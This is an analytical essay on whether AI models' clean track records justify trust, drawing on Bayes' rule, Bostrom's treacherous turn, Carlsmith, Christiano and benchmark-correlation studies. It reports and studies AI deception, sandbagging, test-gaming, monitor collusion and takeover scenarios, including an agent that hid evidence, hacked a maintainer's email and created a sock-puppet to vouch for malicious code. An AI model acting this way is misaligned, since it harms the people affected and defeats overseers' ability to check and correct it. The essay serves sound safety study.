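| B | Alignment gets worse | Enough of the problem for people to notice |
| C | Models develop their own long-term goals and stop trying to follow instructions | Good behaviour, because by then the models can hide the change |
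| D | Models already have such goals | Good behaviour, until it is too late |

Barak thinks we are in A and should watch constantly for B. Tests miss some things, but Barak doesn't think the gap between observed and actual alignment could be unlimited.

We can use Bayes' rule to see which of these scenarios today's record counts against. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking all four are equally likely. A, B and C would each have produced the good behaviour seen so far, but under D, where models already have hidden goals, there was a 90% chance that one would have revealed them by now. Since none has, the assessor should lower D from 25% to about 3% and raise the other three to about 32% each.

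So a good record can be strong evidence against D without helping to distinguish A from C, the scenario many critics fear most. To argue against C, optimists need a reason to think that the change would not happen or that people would foresee it.

Models should go through a stage of hiding their goals badly before they become good at it. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, recommends monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming when it first emerges. If developers watch carefully and see no clumsy attempts, it is less likely that a well-behaved model is hiding its goals. The argument is weaker if a model can become a competent schemer very quickly, or if developers remove the clumsy attempts without removing their cause.

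### How correction improves the visible record

Developers have good reason to train a model out of any misbehaviour they find, but doing so tends to improve the visible record whether or not it fixes the underlying problem.

Suppose a model has 100 bad tendencies and the developer's tests can detect 80 of them. Each round of training halves the number the tests detect, so after four rounds they detect only 5. If training removed the other 75, the model has 25 left, including the 20 that the tests could never detect. But if a third of the corrections only taught the model to hide the tendency, it has 50 left, and the test results are the same.

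Even when every correction works, the record exaggerates the improvement, because detected problems fall by 94% and actual ones by only 75%. This differs from an ordinary track record, where nobody keeps adjusting the system until it passes. Developers can reduce the distortion by keeping some tests that they never train against, though they will be tempted to adjust the system after a bad result on those too.

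Leike replies to this objection that automated auditing alone would not be convincing, but that fixed tests, interpretability tools, researchers' own investigations and use by millions of people all support the same conclusion. Leike also argues that a model trained only to predict text is neither aligned nor misaligned, so later training has no hidden misalignment to cover up. Researchers who deliberately tried to make models misaligned had to work hard to do it, and further training then removed the misalignment.

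Anthropic has also looked at whether its models behave well only because they suspect a test. Leike says Anthropic found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect tests. The final model suspected tests less and behaved better. If suspicion had been the main reason for good behaviour, we would expect behaviour to have got worse.

This is good evidence against one explanation, but researchers can remove only the test awareness they know how to detect. Widespread use is weaker evidence than you might expect from the number of users, because most users would not recognise a subtle deception and few give a model any chance to do something catastrophic.

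### Whether models can watch each other

Much of Barak's optimism rests on the fact that developers can use one copy of a model to monitor another. Barak argues that this works because each copy does the task in its own instructions, so a copy told to report on another's work will generally do so. Barak, who teaches at Harvard, doesn't expect the same of human twins and would never ask one to supervise the other's exam.

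Barak calls this condition "bounded misalignment". Models make mistakes and cut corners, but their failures are related to the task, so a developer can catch more of them by adding monitors or changing the monitors' instructions. If the models shared a secret goal, a hundred monitors might all collude with the agent they were meant to watch.

A dispute about ChatGPT shows what bounded misalignment can look like. A user asked for quotations from a scanned document and reported that the model made them up, then made up more when asked for real ones. The user thought this was close to lying because the inventions so closely resembled what they wanted. Others thought it was an ordinary hallucination, a confident error common in language models. On either account the model was trying to produce what the user had asked for, so another copy with access to the text could have caught the inventions.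 Still, a refund agent that invented a delivery record to satisfy a customer would be a serious problem for its owner.

Monitors can also fail together without colluding. If three monitors each miss 10% of bad actions independently, only 0.1% will get past all three. But if the monitors are copies that all overlook the same 5% of bad actions, adding more copies won't bring the share missed below 5%.

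Barak says two developments would undermine this approach. Models might start to show the same persistent goals whatever role they were given, or companies might replace many separate copies with one AI that talks to everyone and remembers everything. The first would be evidence about the models, but companies can choose to avoid the second.

Monitoring has become harder since Barak wrote the four fake graphs in March 2026. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a September essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less effective. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor for misbehaviour. This weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument in particular, because the absence of plots in a model's reasoning is weaker evidence if the model can leave them out.

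Astra also behaves better in everyday use. Mowshowitz, in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, calls it substantially more aligned than the older Sol in this practical sense, but adds that it won't cheat where it would expect to be caught. Such a model would have a cleaner record than its predecessor even if it were equally willing to cheat. A fall in detected cheating is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it was for models that cheated without considering whether anyone would notice. This doesn't mean that Astra has the secret long-term goal that scenario C would require.

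### Did anyone expect weak models to be dangerous?

Many people who worry about superintelligence expected the trouble to start when AI could do things that people couldn't check. They never expected models below human level to be unmanageable. On this view, everybody predicted today's good behaviour, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Leike accepts much of this and says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model's behaviour will be like chasing a score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust. Leike admits that Anthropic spent much of 2025 working on how to oversee tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress.

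Optimists reply that pessimists must count good behaviour as evidence as well as bad. Many people treated the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as a warning about future AI. If it was evidence that future AI would be dangerous, then the fact that later chatbots haven't behaved that way must be evidence against that danger.

The logic is sound, but how much good behaviour should raise confidence depends on how surprising it would be if the danger were real. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that today's methods will keep working on much stronger AI. Suppose also that, if the methods will keep working, the chance of seeing well-behaved models at this stage was 99%.

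| Chance of today's good behaviour if the methods will later fail | Assessor's confidence that they will keep working |
|---|---|
| 95% | 51% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 91% |

Pessimists put themselves near the top row. Optimists think today's models are much more surprising than that under older theories, which led people to expect that capable AI would ruthlessly pursue a goal and that human values would be very hard to teach. The models' grasp of human values seems to be a real surprise, much more so than their obedience while people can still check their work.

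### Whether improvement is fast enough

Even in scenario A, things could go badly. Barak thinks alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes, and lists dishonesty, cheating and vulnerability to attack as unsolved problems.

Suppose each generation of models makes serious mistakes half as often per task as the last but does ten times as much work. One serious mistake a year becomes 5, then 25, then 125, even though an owner who looked only at the failure rate would see steady progress. The failure rate would have to fall tenfold each generation to keep the number of mistakes constant, and a hundredfold to keep the total harm constant if each mistake also did ten times as much harm.

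According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the level of safety people accept from nuclear reactors. He thinks they won't do so without regulation.

Barak answers that people can keep AI out of the most dangerous work until it is reliable enough, and can invest more in safety, as the aviation industry did. But he also says that governments and other institutions show no sign of getting ready, so his answer is hard to rely on.

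### How these views held up during 2026

Leike does not appear to have withdrawn the January argument. Garriga-Alonso has since conceded that parts of the case for alignment by default may have been naive, but has not retracted it.

By July, Barak was still optimistic but put more emphasis on what happens when AI does AI research. Each generation would then help align the next, and Barak thinks misalignment will either grow or shrink, because it is very unlikely to stay exactly level. If each generation had 10% less misalignment than the last, 12% of the original amount would remain after 20 generations. If each had 10% more, misalignment would grow to nearly seven times the original amount. Barak believes developers can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, but says this "remains to be seen".

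Later that summer, according to *AI 183 Pre Post Mortem*, OpenAI published its account of how one of its internal models had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Barak generally regards detecting misbehaviour as a good sign, because it shows that monitoring works. It does show that, but an incident also shows that the model would do something its developer didn't want, and the optimists' case depends on such incidents staying small enough to learn from.

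Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cites the "continued difficulty of alignment" and a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) relays an Axios report in which at least 24 sources said researchers could not control the most advanced models. These people may have seen stronger models than those Leike and Barak wrote about, but their statements are much less specific than test results.

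In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with the optimists that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about their successors. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

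## The case that the record stops counting once an AI could do irreversible harm

Hubinger thinks most current models are well aligned but fears what their successors will do. Those views are consistent if good behavior stops being informative once an AI is capable enough. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tells a story about how that could happen.

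In one scenario, AI systems gradually take over the driving of trains and cars and the control of military drones. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude from years of data that smarter AI is safer. Then some researchers develop a general AI and test it in a closed environment. It behaves better and better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, and it destroys humanity.

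These researchers had a long record and careful tests, and the people who warned them had been wrong every time before, so they weren't obviously reckless. But in the story, greater intelligence makes an AI safer up to a point and more dangerous beyond it. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, which comes "without warning or provocation".

### A turn without earlier pretence

In the best-known version of the argument, the AI wants something people would not allow, so it deceives them by behaving well until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom adds that it might even deliberately malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigate think they have learned something about AI and trust their next system more. The AI might do this if it expected the next system to have similar goals.

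A treacherous turn doesn't require earlier pretence. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by being useful and pleasant and by making money. As it becomes more capable, it pleases the sponsor more, until it is clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

Until then the AI was sincerely trying to please the sponsor, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong. This is an extreme case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Barnett's argument that language models are not pretending therefore counts against only the first version.

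### What 3,000 clean refunds show about a patient agent

Bayes' rule shows how much a good record should increase trust:

odds of untrustworthy, after the record = odds before × (chance of the record if untrustworthy ÷ chance of the record if trustworthy)

A track record supports trusting a system only to the extent that an untrustworthy system would have produced a worse record. Suppose the refund agent's owner initially puts the chance that the agent is untrustworthy at 10%, and a trustworthy agent would certainly have completed 3,000 refunds without misconduct.

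| How an untrustworthy agent would behave | Chance of 3,000 clean refunds | Chance that the agent is untrustworthy after them |
|---|---|---|
| It slips once in 1,000 tasks | 5% | 0.5% |
| It slips once in 10,000 tasks | 74% | 7.6% |
| It behaves well until the stakes are high | 100% | 10% |

A longer record helps in the first two rows. After 30,000 clean refunds, the figure in the second row would also be about 0.5%. But the figure in the last row would still be 10% after 30 million.

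The owner won't know which row applies. If the owner splits the initial 10% equally between the first and last rows, 3,000 clean refunds reduce it to 5.5%, and no number of clean refunds can bring it below 5.3%. Saying that the record stops counting is therefore a slight exaggeration, because the record still helps to rule out careless agents, though it provides no evidence against patient ones.

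Whether 5.5% is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. If it can issue refunds of up to $200 and staff would notice a theft within a day, the owner might lose a few hundred dollars before replacing it. If it can also empty the shop's bank account, the owner is accepting up to a 5.5% chance of bankruptcy on the same evidence. Either theft would prove that the agent was untrustworthy, but the owner could use that knowledge only if the shop survived.

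The owner could try to expose a patient agent by staging tempting opportunities, such as access to a fake bank account. If each test had an independent 10% chance of tempting an untrustworthy agent, passing 20 tests would reduce the probability that the agent is untrustworthy from 10% to about 1.3%. If the agent could always tell that the account was fake, passing would give no evidence that it was trustworthy.

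### Carlsmith's "generalization without room for mistakes"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this reasoning to AI that could escape human control. He argues that developers can safely train and test an AI only in situations where it couldn't escape if it tried, yet they need it to behave well in situations where it could. If it takes control, they can't correct the mistake and try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

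The refund agent's owner could fill a similar gap in the evidence with about 160 supervised trials of the new tasks, but nobody can run such trials to find out whether an AI would take over the world if it had the chance.

Carlsmith doesn't think this alone makes the problem very hard, since people often predict behaviour they have never seen. He lists five difficulties that make it worse for advanced AI:

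- People can't always judge behaviour even in a safe test. An AI might take thousands of complicated actions in a field they don't understand, or tell them something they can't check. If they unknowingly reward it for lying, they may teach it to lie.
- Developers may recognise bad behaviour but be unable to train it away. For example, people can still trick models into breaking rules that the models are capable of following.
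- Some useful tests are impossible even though they would be safe. Developers can't observe how a model would behave if it were much more intelligent, and they can't train it on thousands of tasks that each take months. As AI becomes more capable, fewer tests are safe at all. It might be dangerous even to talk to an AI that is good enough at manipulation.
- The AI may work against the tests, for instance by deliberately doing badly so that people underestimate it.
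- Nobody understands the inside of these systems well enough to predict what they will do in a new situation.

The refund agent's owner has milder versions of most of these problems, but staff can check whether a refund went to the right customer and can usually recover the money if it didn't. A track record is less reliable when people can't check the work, and less relevant when the AI has options they can't safely test.

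Carlsmith grants that errors in training might produce an AI that sometimes lies or cheats without producing one that would kill people as soon as it could. He also points out that an AI only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one.

Surviving the first dangerous situation would not end the problem, because failure in each new kind of dangerous situation could also do irreversible harm. But Carlsmith thinks an early success would be meaningful evidence that the developers' methods work, and that the AI they had made safe could help with later situations. So on his view, a track record can start to count again after the first success.

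### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn to build safe machines by watching earlier ones fail. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can do this only with AI that is too weak to kill everyone. In their view, safety methods have to work the first time developers build an AI that is strong enough, even though nobody has tested those methods on anything like it.

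*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but summarises its argument that developers will fail to align a much more intelligent AI. Such an AI, the argument goes, will have options that did not exist in training. It might, for example, be able to replace people with puppets that say "you are so helpful". Developers can't have trained it to reject this, because it could not do it during training. The AI could pursue a vast range of goals, most of which people would not survive.

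The first part of this argument is strong, because testing a weaker system doesn't settle how a stronger one will use options that the weaker one lacked. But even if most goals would be fatal, it doesn't follow that AI will probably have a fatal one, because developers don't pick goals at random. They train models on human writing and then reward them for following instructions. The essay points out that models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, have also followed them in programming and in other languages.

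The essay puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of AI takeover above 98%. If a dangerous AI would have behaved just as well as a safe one so far, today's good behaviour is no reason for him to lower his estimate, or for someone who started at 10% to raise theirs. Showing that the risk is 98% requires other arguments.

### Christiano's warning

Training gives one reason to start with a high estimate. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member, helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

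Christiano put the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow it down, but thinks the risk would be exceptionally high even then. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate for the coming year. These numbers are one expert's judgement, though few people have thought about the question for as long.

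Christiano's reason bears directly on track records. Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that training rewards an AI for getting a high score rather than for actually helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

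An AI that cares about its score and one that cares about the people it works for will build up the same record wherever graders can judge the work properly. They behave differently when there is an easier way to get the score, such as deceiving the graders or taking control of the grading.

Better grading would therefore help. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he expects better graders and fixes for this kind of cheating to be useful for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution during the very rapid progress he expects. In the lectures, he called for developers to slow down immediately by not training bigger and smarter models until they have a reliable way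 to slow down later.

### Doubts inside the companies

Sources in the Axios report mentioned earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited set of customers, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced a plan.

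Unlike Bostrom's worry, these doubts come partly from internal tests in which the models were hard to control. A model that resists control in tests has a bad record, and its developer can justify withholding it on that basis, without a theory that an AI might behave well while waiting for a chance to do harm. That theory will matter more if a later version passes every test, because the developer will have to decide whether training has fixed the problem or only hidden it.

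Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove Carlsmith's problem either. A model that writes the company's code and helps train its successor may have more dangerous options there than as a public chatbot.

### Trusting a friend who has never had the chance

Carlsmith argues that we can sometimes trust people in situations we have never seen them in. For example, he is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had it.

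That confidence is surely reasonable, but it doesn't come only from Bob's own record. Billions of people have had opportunities to kill their friends, and very few have done so, so Bob belongs to a large and reassuring reference class. The first AI able to overpower humanity would have no reference class of its own, and the dispute is over whether people or weaker AI systems are a suitable substitute.

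Friendship is also a poor guide to what somebody would do with unlimited power. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* mentions a college friend who seemed kind and ethical but said that, given the option, he would kill everyone alive and replace them with a "computronium soup" designed to feel as much pleasure as possible. This came out in conversation, and years of good behaviour toward his friends would not have revealed it.

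Carlsmith also mentions the moon landing, which worked on the first try that mattered. But NASA had rehearsed nearly everything except the landing itself on earlier flights. The moon's gravity is also the same during a test, whereas an AI that recognises tests might behave differently in them.

Carlsmith's most promising answer is that developers can study an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can study a person. They can put it in a huge number of safe situations, change one detail at a time and rerun them at computer speed. He expects AI systems to go through much more testing than people do, even for the most trusted jobs. With enough of this work, researchers might develop a psychology of AI that predicts its behaviour in new situations, much as our knowledge of people helps us predict Bob's.

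The record is useful only if the AI is not distorting the results. Carlsmith agrees, and makes preventing such distortion a separate step in his approach. If developers could be sure they had prevented it, the remaining problem would be more like ordinary science, because they could study how an AI's behaviour changed with smaller changes in its options. The record would then be useful again, but only because developers had established by other means that the AI wasn't distorting it.

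### Whether small steps avoid the leap

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* details a plan like Leike's that avoids one enormous leap. Developers could first build an AI they can trust with research projects that would take a person 12 months, work they can still check. They would then ask it to build an AI that people can trust with 24-month projects, and so on. Each generation has to align only a slightly more capable successor, and the effort available for supervision grows as the systems become more capable.

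This sounds circular, since a weaker AI has to judge a stronger one. The essay suggests giving the supervisor information that the new AI lacks. For example, the supervisor could ask for forecasts of past events and withhold the outcomes, which would let it grade forecasts it couldn't have made. Many copies of the supervisor could also check the work of one successor.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of solving alignment would already be too intelligent and too dangerous to trust. The essay answers that a research assistant might well be able to seize power, but to do so it would have to disobey instructions on a task much like those it was trained on. Such a task is a smaller change from its training than being put in charge of an army and told to do what it thinks best.

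I think this is a good answer to the claim that disaster is nearly certain, because it shows how an AI could pass the critical point without its work changing much. But this answer helps only if the AI has really learned to follow instructions. An AI that obeys because it expects disobedience to be caught would have the same record on the 12-month projects, and might disobey on the next one if it no longer expected that.

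Commenters on the essay raised a practical version of this worry. A program can check whether a model cheated on a one-hour coding task, for instance by altering the tests, yet models still cheat. It is much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or only better at avoiding supervision. If the first generation of AIs gets this wrong, later ones may inherit the mistake.

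Small steps also provide a warning only if a dangerous AI would act before it is likely to succeed. Suppose it attempts a takeover as soon as it sees a 5% chance of success. If its judgement is accurate and its abilities grow gradually, the first attempt will fail about 95% of the time, and people will learn that it is dangerous. If it waits for a 90% chance, the first attempt will fail only 10% of the time.

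An AI might be impatient because its developer will replace it within months. But Bostrom's example of an AI that malfunctions in a reassuring way shows why it might not mind being replaced. If it expects its successor to share its goals, it can leave the attempt to the successor. People also need time to learn from each step. Gibbs reports a scenario from Christiano in which AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which might leave time for only one or two new models.

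### Whether bad liars give themselves away

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks a dangerous AI would reveal itself long before it became powerful. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that an AI with limited computing resources will find it much easier to adopt human values than to fake them. Lies quickly become complicated to maintain, and people living in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting its customs. If an AI did try to deceive people, it would be bad at it at first, and people would catch it. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this scenario a "sordid stumble".

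The sock puppets in the title of Field's article come from a case that partly supports his argument. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. People discovered the deception even though it was elaborate.

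So some AI systems do deceive clumsily, and we learn something from catching them. But by Goertzel's argument, a clean record is reassuring only if developers distrust a system after catching it deceiving. In practice they usually correct the model and continue, and as we saw, correction can remove the visible problems faster than the hidden ones.

His argument also assumes that the AI has little computing power beyond what it needs for its work, which looks less plausible now that developers let models reason at length before they act. Developers also put more pressure on ability than on values. *Treacherous Turn* observes that many tasks reward an AI for being more capable in general, while few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a person.

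Some deception might have no clumsy stage. Suppose the refund agent's developer trains it on customers' satisfaction ratings. The agent might learn that a confident tone raises ratings, then that a vague answer about a delayed payment does better than an honest one. Each change would be small and would improve its record, and it would never have to decide to start lying.

The IEET essay also discusses an argument by Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, that an AI that misunderstood "maximise human happiness" so badly that it put everyone on a dopamine drip would have misunderstood simpler requests much earlier. This is a good argument against the worry that an AI will fail to understand people, and language models have largely confirmed it by interpreting ordinary requests well. But the sponsor's AI understood what the sponsor would have wanted. It passed the earlier tests because doing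 what the sponsor wanted was then the best way to achieve its goal.

### Whether the argument proves too much

If good behaviour can't show that an AI is safe, it may seem that nothing can. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument with sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God probably doesn't exist, because the world contains suffering that seems to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists reply that human understanding is too limited for us to conclude that suffering has no purpose just because we can't see one.

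Danaher sees the same move in the treacherous turn. Critics suggest testing an AI in a closed environment until people are satisfied that it is benevolent. The reply is that the AI may only seem benevolent, because its plans may be too long and clever for people to detect. It might even fail some harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it is.

Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis. They argue that someone who finds a badly injured child in the woods could never be sure whether to help, because the child's suffering might serve some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may have similar consequences for AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz, might already have been waiting for a chance to do harm.

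Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to reject the argument as absurd, because it resembles David Hume's point that we can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow just because it always has. Hume was right in a sense, but nobody lives as if the sunrise were in doubt. The other is to accept the argument and conclude that people should be even more worried than Bostrom is, and should stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but asks how plausible a scenario has to be before it should influence what people do.

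Bayes' rule gives a partial answer. The treacherous turn means that a clean record can't lower the probability that a system is a patient deceiver, but the record doesn't raise that probability either. If the chance that Watson was a patient deceiver was one in a billion before it played its first quiz, it was still about one in a billion afterwards, and people could keep using it without ruling out deception. They can also still learn from a system's behaviour about its skill, its carelessness and any other fault it has no reason or ability to hide.

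The comparison with God also fails in one useful respect, because researchers can copy an AI, alter its situation or internal state, and compare the results, which nobody can do with God. Danaher notes that developers are worse off in another respect, since they see an AI mainly in artificial tests, while believers can treat the whole world as evidence about its creator. That is a reason to seek evidence beyond ordinary tests, not to give up on evidence.

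Danaher's demand for plausibility is still fair, because the bare possibility of a treacherous turn would justify distrusting any machine. To take that possibility seriously, we need specific facts about a system, such as whether it can plan, whether it can recognise a test and whether its training rewarded it for misleading people. When Danaher was writing in 2015, Watson and the self-driving car gave almost no cause for concern on any of these points, but an agent that invents a user to win over a suspicious maintainer gives much more.

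## Does skill on one kind of task predict skill on another?

By the earlier calculation, the refund agent's 3,000 clean refunds are worth about 16 supervised disputes if the correlation between the two skills is 0.5, and about 196 if it is 0.9. Much of the disagreement about narrow records therefore depends on how strongly skills correlate, which researchers can measure. They have mostly done so on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to compare AI models.

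### How closely benchmark scores move together

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked whether models that rank high on one of about 15 benchmarks also rank high on the others. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding.

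The small gap between those last two figures is good evidence that skill carries over, because the second figure would be much lower if being good at maths had little to do with being good at coding. If we treat these as ordinary correlations and keep K at 50, a correlation of 0.73 makes the 3,000 refunds worth about 55 disputes. They would be worth about 80 using the figure for the same category and about 42 using the figure for different categories. That would be a useful head start for the owner, but staff would still need to supervise the agent's first disputes.

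Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman explained this with a single factor called g, for general intelligence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that the term refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities. Models could have hundreds of skills without any general factor if being good at one skill did not make a model more likely to be good at another.

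*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) looked for such a factor in the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and each benchmark's correlation with it was above 0.76. If one factor accounts for all the correlations among benchmarks, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with that factor. A typical pair here should therefore correlate at about 0.75, close to Epoch AI's figure, and the weakest pair should reach about 0.58.

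Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a related analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks into a single score. The largest component accounted for about half the variance. This share may be lower than 75% because the benchmarks cover more varied work, including watching videos and running a factory in a computer game. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled them in using the scores of similar models.

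### Why one model can still disappoint

Suppose the correlation between skill at refunds and skill at disputes is 0.73, and the agent is one standard deviation better than average at refunds. We should expect it to be better than average at disputes too, but there is about a one in seven chance that it is worse than average.

A correlation also shows only how agents compare with each other, not how hard the new work is. Suppose every agent fails ten times as often at disputes as at refunds. The correlation between the two failure rates would be perfect, but an agent that failed 4% of refunds would fail 40% of disputes. To predict a success rate, the owner needs to know how well agents do at disputes on average, which requires testing a few of them on disputes.

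The benchmark figures probably overstate how much a record helps an owner choose between current agents. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank the second above the first. For a similar reason, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest component in benchmark scores can be expected to reflect model size. If the skill of the agents the owner is considering varies only a third as much as that of the models in the full data, a correlation of 0.73 falls to about 0.34.

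Measurement noise makes the correlation between two benchmarks look weaker than it is. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, warns that the overall scores contain a lot of noise. If noise accounted for a tenth of the variance on each of two benchmarks, an observed correlation of 0.73 would mean a true one of about 0.81.

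The reason the scores move together also matters. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But on a task that no developer had worked on, a generally good model would do well in the deep world and might do badly in the contingent one.

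Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent world in a second component, which was much weaker than the first and only borderline significant. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which were relatively good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work did not make its models exceptional at maths. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, though training on such data could still improve other skills.

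The ideal test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training. But outsiders don't know what the training included, so they can't be sure which tasks meet that standard. The refund agent's owner has the same problem. Developers have an obvious commercial reason to train models on disputed charges, but probably none to train them on this shop's complicated loyalty scheme. So the benchmark correlations are a better guide to how well the agent will handle disputes than to how well it will handle the loyalty scheme.

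### Uneven performance within one model

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they fall short. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. Between August and mid-October, agents working without human help succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

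The odds of success were about 11 times as high for monitoring as for serving code. A company that had tried its agents only on monitoring would have had no warning that they did so much worse on serving code. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and presumably thought the agents had a reasonable chance at them, so the gap could be wider for work in general. But some of the gap may come from differences in task length. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

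METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this unevenness across a wider range of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which compared models' time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, maths contests and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

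METR assumes that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by a constant, which averaged about 1.8 on its software and research tasks. On that assumption, a model that completed half of the software tasks of a given length would complete 2–4% of computer-use tasks of the same length. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy, but noise would not easily explain a gap this large.

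The two kinds of work can look alike to an owner. The refund agent makes payments by sending a command to the shop's software. If settling a dispute means clicking through a card company's website, the refund record is very little evidence of whether the agent can do it, even if the agent understands disputes well.

One weak step can make an agent fail a whole job. In one of the computer-use tests, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that its creators examined. If an agent gets each of nine steps right 99% of the time and a tenth step right half the time, it will finish the whole job only 46% of the time. The owner can therefore look for the step in the new work that is least like anything in the old work.

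A weakness of this kind may not last. METR found that horizons for computer use were roughly two years behind those for software but were growing about as fast. Progress was slower in self-driving, where METR's measure took about 20 months to double, compared with about three months for a maths contest. Physical tasks were also further behind. METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

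Performance is also uneven within one kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. These were mostly software tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

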